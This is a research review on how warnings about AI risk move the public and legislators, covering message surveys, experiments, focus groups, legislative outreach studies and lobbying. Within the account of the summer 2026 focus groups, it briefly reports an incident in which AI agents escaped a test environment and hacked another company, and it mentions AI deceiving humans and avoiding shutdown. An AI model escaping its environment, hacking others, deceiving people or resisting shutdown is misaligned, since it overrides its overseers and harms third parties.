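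It is less clear that this gap explains the weak response to warnings. The research on personal reference that Trippenbach and colleagues cite is mainly about memory. It found that people remember a word better if they have asked themselves whether it describes them, which doesn't show that they ignore dangers they have never experienced. Nuclear war is an obvious counterexample, and *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about it, had a well-known effect on the public. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers could relate to the film because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the Second World War. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any danger that has moved people resembles something they remember.

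The availability heuristic is people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. A report about a teenager who killed himself after confiding in a chatbot gives people an example, but no AI takeover has happened for them to recall. The surge in searches after such reports fits this explanation. But the reports also described a harm that had really happened, which people can reasonably give more weight than a forecast.

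Some people reject warnings about extinction for reasons unrelated to these barriers. In an earlier survey by Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined the reasons people gave for disagreeing. The most common, given by 36% of them, was that other priorities mattered more, especially climate change. If that was their real reason, they had understood the warning but ranked the danger below another one, so a more vivid or less morbid message might not have changed their minds.

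### Fear and a remedy

Health researchers have tested "fear appeals", messages that frighten people about a danger to get them to act, for decades. They distinguish between threat and efficacy. Threat is how severe and likely the danger seems, and efficacy is whether people believe that the recommended action works and that they can carry it out. A leaflet about lung cancer describes a threat, and including a quit-smoking clinic's phone number adds efficacy.

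A 2000 meta-analysis by Kim Witte and Mike Allen found that messages about a strong threat changed behaviour most when they also assured people that they could act effectively against it. Strong threats with little such assurance produced the most defensive reactions, such as denial. A larger meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues in 2015, covering more than 27,000 people, found that fear appeals had a modest average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Messages that described an effective action worked better, but those without one still had some effect, and the researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

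In 2013, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues analysed the few experiments that had varied both threat and efficacy and had measured behaviour. They found that a threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. The meta-analyses differ on whether fear alone has little effect or none, but in all of them a believable remedy helps.

A smoker can reduce her own risk by quitting, but no private action protects anyone from an AI system that escapes human control. The remedy is political, so to act, a reader has to believe both that a law would work and that her letter or vote would help to pass it. A warning can convince her of the danger and still fail to convince her on either point.

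Some communication advice takes this into account. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* describes a test of five policy messages, in which the most persuasive named who was responsible, the choice they were making, what was at stake and what should be done. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm. This advice is consistent with the health research, because people can do nothing about an inevitable harm, but neither the advice nor the research proves that such messages lead to political action.

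### Eighteen messages in competition

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

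They used a method called best-worst or maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the messages, picked at random, and the respondent chose the most compelling and the least compelling. That makes 15,945 questions and 63,780 appearances of a message, so each of the 18 appeared about 3,540 times. The simplest way to score a message is:

score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) / times shown

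If respondents chose at random, they would pick each message as best and as worst about 886 times each, and it would score zero. A message picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 600 times would score (1,200 − 600) / 3,540, or about +0.17. Scores can range from −1 to +1.

The advantage of the method is that respondents have to choose. On an ordinary rating scale they can call every message very persuasive.

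Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Respondents were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling. Existential risk came last overall and ranked last or second-last in most groups, but it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

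These scores can't show whether a message about extinction works. Every question produces one "best" and one "worst", so the average score across all the messages is zero whatever people think of them. Suppose that 5% of people would sign a petition without reading any message, 25% after reading about extinction and 30% after reading about jobs. Extinction would rank below jobs even though it had multiplied the number of signatures by five. It would also rank below jobs if the figures were 5%, 5% and 6%, and the extinction message had no effect. The survey couldn't distinguish these cases because it had no group that read no message. A campaigner who can afford only one advertisement can still use the ranking to choose between the messages.

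The ranking also depends on how well Trippenbach and colleagues wrote the three messages for each theme. One mental health message, in which someone says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled the theme's average down from about zero. A thousand respondents are enough to measure 18 messages fairly precisely, but three messages are a small sample of what could be said about a theme such as extinction.

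The order of the themes also doesn't fit the theory that people recoil from reminders of death. Weapons of mass destruction and children both did better than inequality, which involves no deaths, even though such weapons kill people and focus groups discussing children repeatedly brought up teenagers who had taken their own lives. The result fits the theory about personal reference better, because most people have a job or know a child. But the focus groups also revealed a weakness in the winning theme, jobs. People cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw the danger as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

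Seismic wrote the paper with Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. These organisations are not neutral, since the result supports the campaign they favour, which focuses on everyday harms. But they also worry about catastrophic risks, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about extinction to do badly.

### Fear, hope and single victims

An experiment with a control group produced different results for warnings about extinction. For her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a version of an article saying that future AI might cause a catastrophe because people misused it or because it got out of control. One version covered only the dangers, a more hopeful one described promising efforts to reduce them, and a mixed one moved from fear to hope.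 The fourth group was the control.

The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed and then the hopeful one. Participants rated the existential risk from AI from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). Among those who read the frightening article, 9% chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share choosing 1 was a third of the control group's. The frightening article might have raised perceived risk further if readers had not found it less credible than the others.

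The articles ranked differently on support for a federal agency to regulate AI. All three increased support compared with the control group. The hopeful article had the highest average, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that hope works better than fear. Johanna's further analysis suggests that readers of the hopeful article were more likely to think regulation would be effective, as the research on efficacy would predict. Within the sample, people who felt more fear also supported regulation more.

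The frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. This may be because a pause needs less explanation than an agency. A frightened reader can want something to stop without believing that officials know how to manage it.

These results need some caution because Johanna tested only one article for each emotion, so a difference could come from something else in the text. She also wrote that she had tested too many things without robust hypotheses. Lightspeed Grants paid for the sample.

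Another student project tested whether a story about one person alarms people more than a statistic. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports the results of Tabi Ward's honours thesis, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about a risk such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that gave the problem's scale in numbers. Every story increased concern, and the versions about an individual increased it more.

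The two versions differed by only 0.06 points on the scale of concern (p = 0.016). About two-thirds of that difference was associated with how vivid readers found the story, and the rest was indistinguishable from zero once the researchers adjusted for vividness and a sense of control. But they did not vary vividness separately, so readers who were already more concerned may simply have found the stories more vivid.

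Ward's most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed with AI. Unlike the others, which came from news reports, it described a possible future. A warning can therefore be vivid before the harm has happened, though this is easier with a poisoning than with a loss of human control, because readers already know what it is like to be ill.

Frightening material can also make people think worse of AI in general without convincing them of the specific danger. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, questioned 97 Americans before and after they read excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and major harms to society. They reported Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit a change in opinion than no change. The factor was about 147,000 for the view that AI was bad for society, which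 is overwhelming evidence of a change, and 37 for confidence in safety testing, which fell. It was unclear whether people became more worried about losing control of AI, although some of the excerpts compared its power with that of nuclear weapons.

There was no control group, and the questions about safety testing were different before and after, so some of that fall may be due to the change in questions. This objection applies less to the question about AI's effect on society.

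In the main part of the experiment, Hou and colleagues found that describing AI in human terms made little or no difference to readers' views, contrary to what critics of such language fear. They gave another 718 people neutral articles with or without phrases about how models "think" and "make decisions". *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an older study by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, found that pictures of menacing film robots did not change opinions by themselves either. But people who read about AI as a "Pandora's box" supported it less than those who read about it as a source of social progress. A message's claims seem to matter more than its wording or pictures.

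### A lecture and two rounds of focus groups

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University about the book he had written with Yudkowsky. He then answered questions from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and from the audience of about 180 people. Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares asked attendees how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of the 89 attendees whose two responses could be matched.

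The average answer rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but attendees had to choose from seven ranges, so this was a move from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

The change was greatest among people who had heard little about the subject, of whom 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among those who had heard a great deal, 22% raised it. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. An hour of argument would plausibly have less effect on people who had already heard the arguments, but the expert group is too small to support any conclusion about experts.

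People who chose to attend a talk about a book with that title are not a typical audience. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll that used the same wording. The study had no control group, and Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk. Some attendees may have felt pressure to agree with him, and the results leave out people who left early.

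Kestin raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values because they learn from human writing, but estimates still rose. By contrast, AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* tested arguments for AI risk on Americans, and according to one reader, adding counterarguments reversed the direction of the effect. Perhaps the results differed because Soares could answer the objections. The reader similarly suggested including a response to each counterargument. AI Impacts described its project as "a casual little survey", so neither result is strong evidence. But the contrast matters because people who read about AI outside an experiment usually encounter both sides.

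Focus groups in the summer of 2026 tested a longer argument. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants signal their reaction continuously while they listen to a message, so researchers can see which sentences they react to well or badly.

The message started with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, went on to catastrophic risks, and ended with proposals for regulation. In the first round, in July, it cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and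 hacked into another company. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. They no longer found catastrophic risks implausible.

Unlike the executives' opinions, the account of Hugging Face described a real example of what AI agents could do, and it may have worked better partly because this was news to people. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, just under half of Americans correctly judged AI's ability to deceive humans, and even fewer correctly judged its ability to take steps to avoid being shut down.

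However, the two rounds were not a controlled comparison. Engagious also replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction. The rounds had different participants and took place several weeks apart. Engagious's summary doesn't give the number of participants or name a funder, and focus groups are usually small.

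Some participants who accepted that there was a danger were also unsure that the proposed remedies would work. Some liberals expected companies to ignore regulations or the government to enforce them badly, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators. Some conservative men worried that nothing would stop China if the United States restrained itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

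### Who gives the warning

The most careful experiment on messengers found that it made almost no difference whether a message came from a scientist or a news outlet. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to one of four short texts about AI's effect on the environment. Each text was either positive or negative, and came from either a scientist or a news outlet.

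On a scale from −100 to +100, the negative text lowered people's view of AI's environmental effect by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and 30.4 points when it came from the news. Brodeur and colleagues measured many outcomes, but the messenger clearly affected only one, the appeal of a fridge with AI. An earlier British experiment on home heating, which they cite, also found that the content of a message mattered more than the messenger, who made no difference.

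Scientists and journalists were similar sources in this experiment because the journalist was reporting what scientists had found, so readers could trust the research whichever of them described it. The result is weak evidence of how readers respond to a journalist whose warning scientists dispute, or to warnings of extinction, which readers cannot check against anything and may judge more by who is making them.

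There is some evidence that appeals to authority are weak. In AI Impacts' test, the argument that experts are worried did worst, although campaigners often use it. The arguments that most raised people's estimates of doom were about ordinary human processes getting out of control. Respondents rated every argument, including the control, about equally compelling on average, so the ranking may not be reliable.

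The dial-test results for the executives are harder to interpret. Conservatives may have distrusted these men in particular, or anyone who warns about a product he sells. Trippenbach and colleagues report five-country polling in which 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. An experiment would have to attribute the same warning to an executive, a scientist and a celebrity to show how much the speaker matters.

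Trippenbach and colleagues cite research on American elections in the 1940s, which found that voters were influenced mainly by people in their own communities who followed the news. If the same holds for AI, a worried colleague could be a better messenger than a film star or a Nobel laureate, but a survey experiment in which strangers read a text alone would not detect this.

### From belief to action

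The table compares the main tests. "Delay" is the time between the message and the last measurement.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Delay | Sample | Funder or interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Other messages, no untreated group | Most and least compelling message | None | 1,063 Americans | Organisations that favour public campaigns on AI risk |
| Johanna | Control group | Perceived risk, policy support, intentions | None | 1,200 Americans | Lightspeed Grants |
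| *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* | Before and after, two versions of each story | Concern | None | 1,794 people in three countries | Student thesis |
| Hou and colleagues (frightening texts) | Before and after | Views of AI | None | 97 Americans | American and South Korean public funds |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Control group | Beliefs, policy support, intended purchases | None | 2,142 Americans | Canadian public research council |
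| Kestin and Soares | Before and after | Estimated risk, priority | About an hour | 89 attendees | Speaker is a co-author |
| Engagious | Earlier round with a different script | Reaction while listening | None | Small groups, number not given | Not stated |

None of these studies measured what people did. Most measured intentions or preferences at best, and even these changed less than beliefs. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, the negative text changed beliefs about AI's environmental effect by 29 points but raised support for stricter regulation by only 5. It lowered people's intention to use AI by 9 points and had no detectable effect on whether they preferred an AI-enabled thermostat to a traditional one. The thermostat comparison is a little unfair, because the text was about AI in general.

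Johanna asked whether participants planned to look for more information on AI risk or start a conversation about it in the next six months. Both the frightening and the hopeful article increased these intentions slightly, but nobody checked later whether participants had acted on them. Strong emotion of either kind was associated with a greater intention to act, so how strongly a warning stirs people may matter more than how gloomy it is.

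Emotion may not be enough to make people act, either. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) describes a randomised test in which people read letters about climate change from an imagined person in the future. The letters stirred emotions but did not make readers more likely to take part in climate action. A letter from the reader's own future child worked no better than one from a stranger, which is slight evidence against the idea that warnings fail because they lack a personal connection. Climate change is much more familiar than AI risk, so the result may not apply to warnings about AI.

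Self-reported change is even weaker evidence. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, 79% of 100 participants said a short text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks. He asked them directly whether the text had changed their views, and people who have just read a warning may say yes out of politeness. Support for regulation rose by a similar share. A story about a gradual loss of control did best of his four texts, but the differences could easily have been due to chance.

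People may also support a policy without believing in the danger behind it. In the first round of dial tests, participants favoured all six proposed measures, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners may therefore not need to alarm people about extinction to win majority support for such measures. Alarm could matter more for getting a few people to put AI ahead of other issues, or to keep pressing a legislator after the first refusal, but the experiments did not test this.

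Measuring how warnings affect action would take much larger experiments. If 2% of people would write to their legislator without any message and a warning raised this to 3%, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Johanna's groups had about 300 people each, and Brodeur and colleagues' had a little over 400. A one-point increase would be too small for either experiment to find, but it would still produce 10,000 extra letters if the warning reached a million people.

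## Studies of what gets legislators' attention

Unlike people in survey experiments, legislators who receive warnings about AI have hundreds of bills to consider, colleagues whose votes they need and a record to defend at the next election. Political scientists have emailed legislators about AI, briefed them in person on other subjects, and compared tweets by members of Congress with tweets by the public. State legislators were as interested in AI's ethical effects as in its economic ones, but few of the bills they introduced became laws that restricted the use of AI.

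### Stories and facts by email

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested which messages about AI state legislators respond to. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 legislative offices. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered facts and a fact sheet. The control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each kind of email had two versions, one about AI's economic and geopolitical importance and one about its social and ethical effects, and they randomly assigned each office one of the six. All the emails invited legislators to a webinar.

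Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on a link to the material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control email, engagement was 34% higher with stories and 28% higher with expert information. The gap between the two is too small to show that stories work better. The ethical and economic versions did equally well, and Schiff and Schiff write in a summary for the London School of Economics that this was true of both parties.

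Both the abstract and that summary report only relative increases. How much these matter in practice depends on how many offices responded to the control email. About 2,400 offices received each kind of content. A 34% increase would mean 17 more offices if 2% of the control group engaged (about 49 offices), and 83 more if 10% did.

A later survey gives a rough idea of how often legislators answer such emails. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports that 129 of the 7,355 state legislators invited to a survey on AI in December 2021 took part, or about 2%. A click takes less effort than a survey, so more offices probably clicked.

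A click is also weak evidence of how a legislator will vote, because it may come from an assistant or from a legislator who opened the fact sheet in order to argue against it. The experiment is good evidence that a story about AI gets a little more attention than an introduction to a think tank, but it did not measure whether anyone changed a position or sponsored a bill.

Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI. Some state legislatures meet for only a month a year, so the members who most need information may have the least time to read it.

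### A story that backfired

A story can get legislators' attention without winning their support. *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) reports a late 2019 experiment that tested messages about public funding for childcare on 623 state legislators. One group read arguments presented through a story about a Denver couple struggling to find affordable care for their two children. A second group read the same arguments without the story, a third read them with a shorter version of the story, and a control group read nothing.

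Legislators who had read only the story were less inclined than the control group to promote the policies, for example by introducing them for debate or asking an assistant for a brief. The difference was 0.36 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.044). Their support for the policies was also 0.27 points lower, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The story's effect on belief in the benefits of childcare was 0.57 points more negative among Republicans than among Democrats.

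The p-value for promoting the policies is just below the usual threshold, and Winett and colleagues tested several outcomes, so the story could have done less harm than the result suggests. The evidence that it did not help is clearer, although in a separate study that autumn the same story increased support among the general public, regardless of party.

Winett and colleagues suggest several reasons. Most of the legislatures had recently debated childcare, so members may have been thinking of their own records. Legislators also have to weigh a policy's cost against other spending, and they use stories to promote their own bills, which may make them suspicious of other people's stories. The message's emphasis on equity may have put off conservatives.

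The childcare result is compatible with the email experiment, because the childcare study measured intentions and the email experiment measured clicks. The issues were also at different stages of political debate. In 2021, most state legislators had probably never taken a public position on AI, so a story was less likely to conflict with one. If that explains why stories did well, they should lose some of their advantage as AI becomes a familiar partisan issue.

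Lawmakers' existing interest in an issue may matter too. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes a study of emails about substance use sent to lawmakers whom the researchers had identified as "legislative champions".

### Whether Congress follows the public

Researchers can't randomly assign the public to worry about AI and measure how Congress responds, so Schiff compared the timing of tweets from 2017 to 2019. His data were 4,895,518 public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He used keyword lists to identify which were about ethics, innovation, or competition with other countries, mainly China.

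Two series that both rise for three years will look related even if neither affects the other. Schiff's models deal with this by accounting for each series' own past. Suppose Congress usually tweets about AI five times a week but tweets eight times this week. If such increases tend to follow weeks when the public was unusually active, public tweets help predict congressional ones.

One of Schiff's models used the previous two weeks of data from the public, Congress and the *Times* together. In that model, public activity accounted for about 9% to 10% of the variation in congressional attention to AI. Congressional activity did not help predict public activity.

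The table shows results from another model, based on tweets by the public and Congress in the same week. Each figure is the number of extra tweets Congress sent when public tweets on a subject rose by one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an ordinary week and a busy one.

| Subject | Extra congressional tweets per week | Increase over the average | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
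| Innovation and the economy | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| International competition | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

The effect was smaller than the percentages suggest. A 22% increase meant one or two more tweets a week from all 535 members of Congress combined. The model also can't show who acted first, because it compares activity in the same week.

Schiff concludes that the public influences Congress on AI in general and on its economic side (innovation), but not on ethics. This contrast is less certain than it appears from the p-values, because the estimate for ethics is also above zero and is close enough to the estimate for innovation that chance could explain the difference.

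Congress also paid attention to ethics. The share of its AI tweets that discussed ethics rose from almost nothing to about half in three years, while the public's share rose only from 5% or 6% to about 8%. Members of Congress must have been getting the idea from someone other than the people tweeting #AI. Schiff thinks these users probably differ from the academics and campaigners who specialise in AI ethics, so his result doesn't show that Congress ignores warnings about ethics, which may reach it by another route.

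Even where public tweets came first, they may not have caused the congressional ones. Twitter users might have noticed a new product one week and congressional offices the next, without either group influencing the other. The data also end three years before ChatGPT. Schiff counted safety under ethics, along with bias and human rights, and had no separate category for existential risk. He notes that "AI safety" became a prominent frame only later.

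Schiff's main finding seems to conflict with earlier work. He reports that Pablo Barberá and colleagues studied 100 policy topics in 2019 and found that the general public did not lead Congress. More attentive groups, including supporters of a legislator's own party, had a modest influence. The two results may be compatible, since people who tweet about AI with a hashtag resemble an attentive group more than the general public.

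*How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from New York University's CSMaP research centre, reports that state legislators respond to both local constituents and national politicians, but most strongly to politically engaged partisans in their own states. If this holds for AI, the large majorities who tell pollsters they are worried may influence a legislator less than a few thousand engaged partisans who keep raising the subject.

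### Briefings in person

Someone who wants to warn a legislator can also brief her at her office. The best evidence on such briefings comes from Adam Zelizer, who was an unpaid intern for a veterans' caucus in a southern state legislature while he was a doctoral student. His dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), examines how legislators learn from briefings, from each other and from group discussion.

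Zelizer described the experiments in *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), a Niskanen Center podcast. In 2015 he met about 75 legislators. He had prepared briefings on 16 bills and chose four at random for each legislator, with about a page of research and 15 minutes of discussion. About one in 20 of the legislators he talked to agreed to cosponsor a bill because of the briefing.

Zelizer returned the next year to see whether the information spread. Legislators in that state shared offices in pairs, and their assistants sat in the same room and talked all day. Using data from both years, he estimated that the effect on an office mate was about 60% as large as the effect on the legislator he had briefed. On that estimate, 33 briefings would persuade one additional office mate to cosponsor a bill.

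Christian Fong found a similar effect in Congress. When a member joined a committee mid-session, colleagues who usually cosponsored that member's bills voted with the member about four more times over the session on the committee's subjects. This is a small share of several hundred votes, but these colleagues already voted together 73% of the time, so there was limited room for an increase. A briefing on AI might therefore have more influence if it reached a member whom others consult on technology.

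Cosponsoring a bill is a public act and better evidence of influence than a click. But Zelizer chose veterans' bills, which hardly anyone opposes, and he expects less information to spread on contested issues. Even a popular bill to help students training as military officers keep their scholarships longer failed, because the state did not want to spend about half a million dollars on it.

ControlAI, a London non-profit that opposes the development of superintelligent AI, has used the same method to warn British parliamentarians of extinction, briefing them individually. By December 2025, more than 100 of them had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. That is many more than Zelizer's results suggest, but ControlAI did not choose at random whom to brief. Members who agreed to a meeting may already have been worried, and signing a statement is easier than sponsoring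 a bill. To measure the effect of the briefings, ControlAI would have to compare the members it briefed with similar ones it had not yet met.

### From bills to laws

Policy attention to AI looks greater when measured by bills introduced than by laws passed. Jacobson and colleagues report that state legislatures introduced nearly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022. Using a different database, they found 19 possible cases of AI legislation that had passed, only five of which regulated the use of AI. The two sources may define an AI bill differently, but they suggest that only about one bill in 30 became a law regulating AI use.

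The number of state laws on AI then rose from 49 in 2023 to 131 in 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index, which also found that mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries rose from 1,557 to 1,889. These counts don't distinguish speeches praising AI from speeches warning about it, or laws that create study groups from bans.

*Investigating the Politics and Content of US State Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, a study by Parinandi and colleagues, found that states made less AI policy when unemployment and inflation were rising. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that officials, like voters, have less time for one issue when others are more pressing.

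### How AI became a partisan issue

In the 2021 survey, Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed about the dangers. Of the 129 legislators, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait. When they had to choose, 73% of all respondents and 70% of Republicans thought AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than a problem that would be fairly easy to address.

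Democrats and Republicans disagreed about remedies. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred lighter oversight. The parties also disagreed about some uses of AI. About half of Democrats thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans. These percentages are approximate because so few legislators responded, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to reply.

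Jacobson and colleagues then examined four sets of debates that led to laws. In 2019, Idaho considered a bill on programs that estimate whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Its supporters first argued that the programs could be racially biased, and the bill required evidence that they were not. Opponents called the problem theoretical. The sponsor, a Republican, dropped the requirement about bias and began to stress the programs' secrecy instead. The bill now required only that the public be able to inspect how the programs worked, and it passed unanimously.

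Something similar happened in Illinois, but in the opposite order. In 2019 both parties supported a law requiring employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required some of these employers to report the race of the people they considered and hired. The amendment passed, but a small group of Republicans voted against it even though it included no penalties.

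Colorado's legislature split along party lines in 2021 over a law against discrimination by insurers' algorithms. Ten insurance associations testified against the bill or asked for major changes, and 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it. The next year, a stricter law on facial recognition won some Republican votes. Six academics spoke or wrote in its favour, and the only two opponents who testified came from a security trade association and Clearview AI, a young company with little lobbying experience. The law covered schools as well as the police, which made it harder for legislators to treat it as another argument about policing.

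In what Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping", a bill's supporters look for the policy field where the parties are least divided. They can present AI as a matter of education, policing, privacy or consumer protection only while it has no settled place in politics. The argument is plausible, but it rests on a few bills that passed, and supporters of bills that failed may have tried the same tactics.

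The agreement seems to have been ending by 2025, when Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI Safety". Jacobson and colleagues think lobbying has become better organised, and that agreement on mild rules had hidden disagreement about strong ones. Some Republicans may have accepted a consent form for AI in hiring because it made the practice seem legitimate, while some Democrats saw it as a first step toward stricter rules.

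Existential risk has an advantage here because neither party had an established position on it, whereas both did on racial discrimination. But most proposals to prevent it require strong regulation, which far more Democrats than Republicans favoured in 2021.

### Lobbying

Lobbyists can stop a warning from leading to action even after legislators have taken an interest in it. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted more than 450 organisations lobbying the federal government on AI in 2023, up from 158 in 2022. Many were hospitals, universities and other users of AI, and some wanted more regulation, so the figures measure how crowded the debate had become, not opposition to safety laws.

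Access also differs by party. When Jacobson and colleagues asked legislators whom they should listen to on AI, Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. Both parties ranked academics second on AI's ethical and social effects, which may help explain why the professors in Colorado were useful.

Industries sometimes lobby against AI. The American Bail Coalition, a trade association of bail insurers, helped to draft Idaho's law and testified for it, because programs that recommend releasing defendants without bail threaten its members' business. A warning about AI can therefore gain powerful allies if an established industry stands to lose, as publishers and record companies do when AI uses copyrighted work. Warnings about extinction have no trade association dedicated to them, although extinction would hurt every industry.

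Campaigners may also have damaged their own case. *Talking to Congress*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a handful of executives, lobbyists and researchers dominate political debate about AI safety. According to the post, many influential people in Washington therefore see proposed safety laws as an attempt by billionaires to control regulation. The post's aim is to get more ordinary constituents to contact Congress, which is a reason to emphasise the problem, but its advice fits the evidence that legislators respond to engaged supporters in their constituencies.

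### Expertise, China and the missing bill

A legislature without technical staff depends on outsiders to explain AI. Congress abolished its advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995. Fong says that when he began reading bills in Congress, he couldn't work out how he would vote on about three-quarters of them, and most were on less technical subjects than AI. Hiring experts would reduce the dependence on outsiders, but in the 2021 survey, support for expanding the government's AI expertise was about 31 percentage points lower among Republican legislators than among Democrats.

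Rivalry with China probably does less to keep legislators from hearing a warning about AI than to keep them from acting on it, because they can accept that AI is dangerous and still cite China as a reason to reject limits. In Schiff's data, the share of Congress's AI tweets that mentioned competition with other countries rose from almost zero in 2017 to about a quarter by the end of 2019. The public's tweets about competition had no detectable effect on that share, and Schiff suggests that members were listening to military and foreign policy experts. But in the email experiment, legislators showed no sign of being more interested in economic and geopolitical competition than in ethics.

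A legislator who accepts a warning also needs a bill to support, and in Kingdon's theory this depends on experts having prepared a proposal in advance. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff found that broad statements about ethics in American AI policy often failed to become specific proposals. He suggests that some solutions were not technically feasible, others conflicted with policymakers' values, and agencies lacked the powers to carry them out.

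Vague warnings also have a political advantage. Jacobson and colleagues found that legislators from both parties could agree when discussing unknown risks or the need for transparency, but began to divide when a bill specified the harm and the remedy. A general statement about extinction can't become law, but a campaigner can get more signatures for it than for a bill that names an agency, a limit on computing power and a penalty.

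Idaho's legislators removed the requirement to show that a program was free of bias partly because they doubted that anyone could test for this. A law that made developers prove their systems could never escape human control would face the same objection. Researchers had ways to measure bias, but there is no accepted test for whether a system could escape human control.

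## Warnings by journalists, celebrities and other non-specialists, case by case

Many of the best-known warnings about AI have come from people who do no research on it, and a warning's reach has been a poor guide to how officials responded. A one-sentence warning in 2023 was followed by a summit, two government institutes and an executive order, although few people searched for it. An essay that drew 80 million views in 2026 contained no requests to legislators. The clearest case of reporting that moved legislators to act concerned teenagers who killed themselves after confiding in chatbots.

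Comparing warnings fairly requires asking the same questions about each: who gave it and on what authority, how far it spread, how people responded, and what officials did within a year. The one-year limit is arbitrary, but without one almost any later law could count as a success.

### Hawking, Musk and Gates

In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three co-authors, including the leading AI researcher Stuart Russell, warned in the British newspaper *The Independent* that creating AI might be the last big event in human history unless people learned to avoid the risks. In October Elon Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". In December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", a remark that became much better known than his article. In January 2015 Bill Gates wrote on Reddit that he didn't understand why some people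 were not concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

Their authority came mostly from success in other fields, and it got them coverage around the world. Some researchers answered that the danger was too remote to matter. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse.

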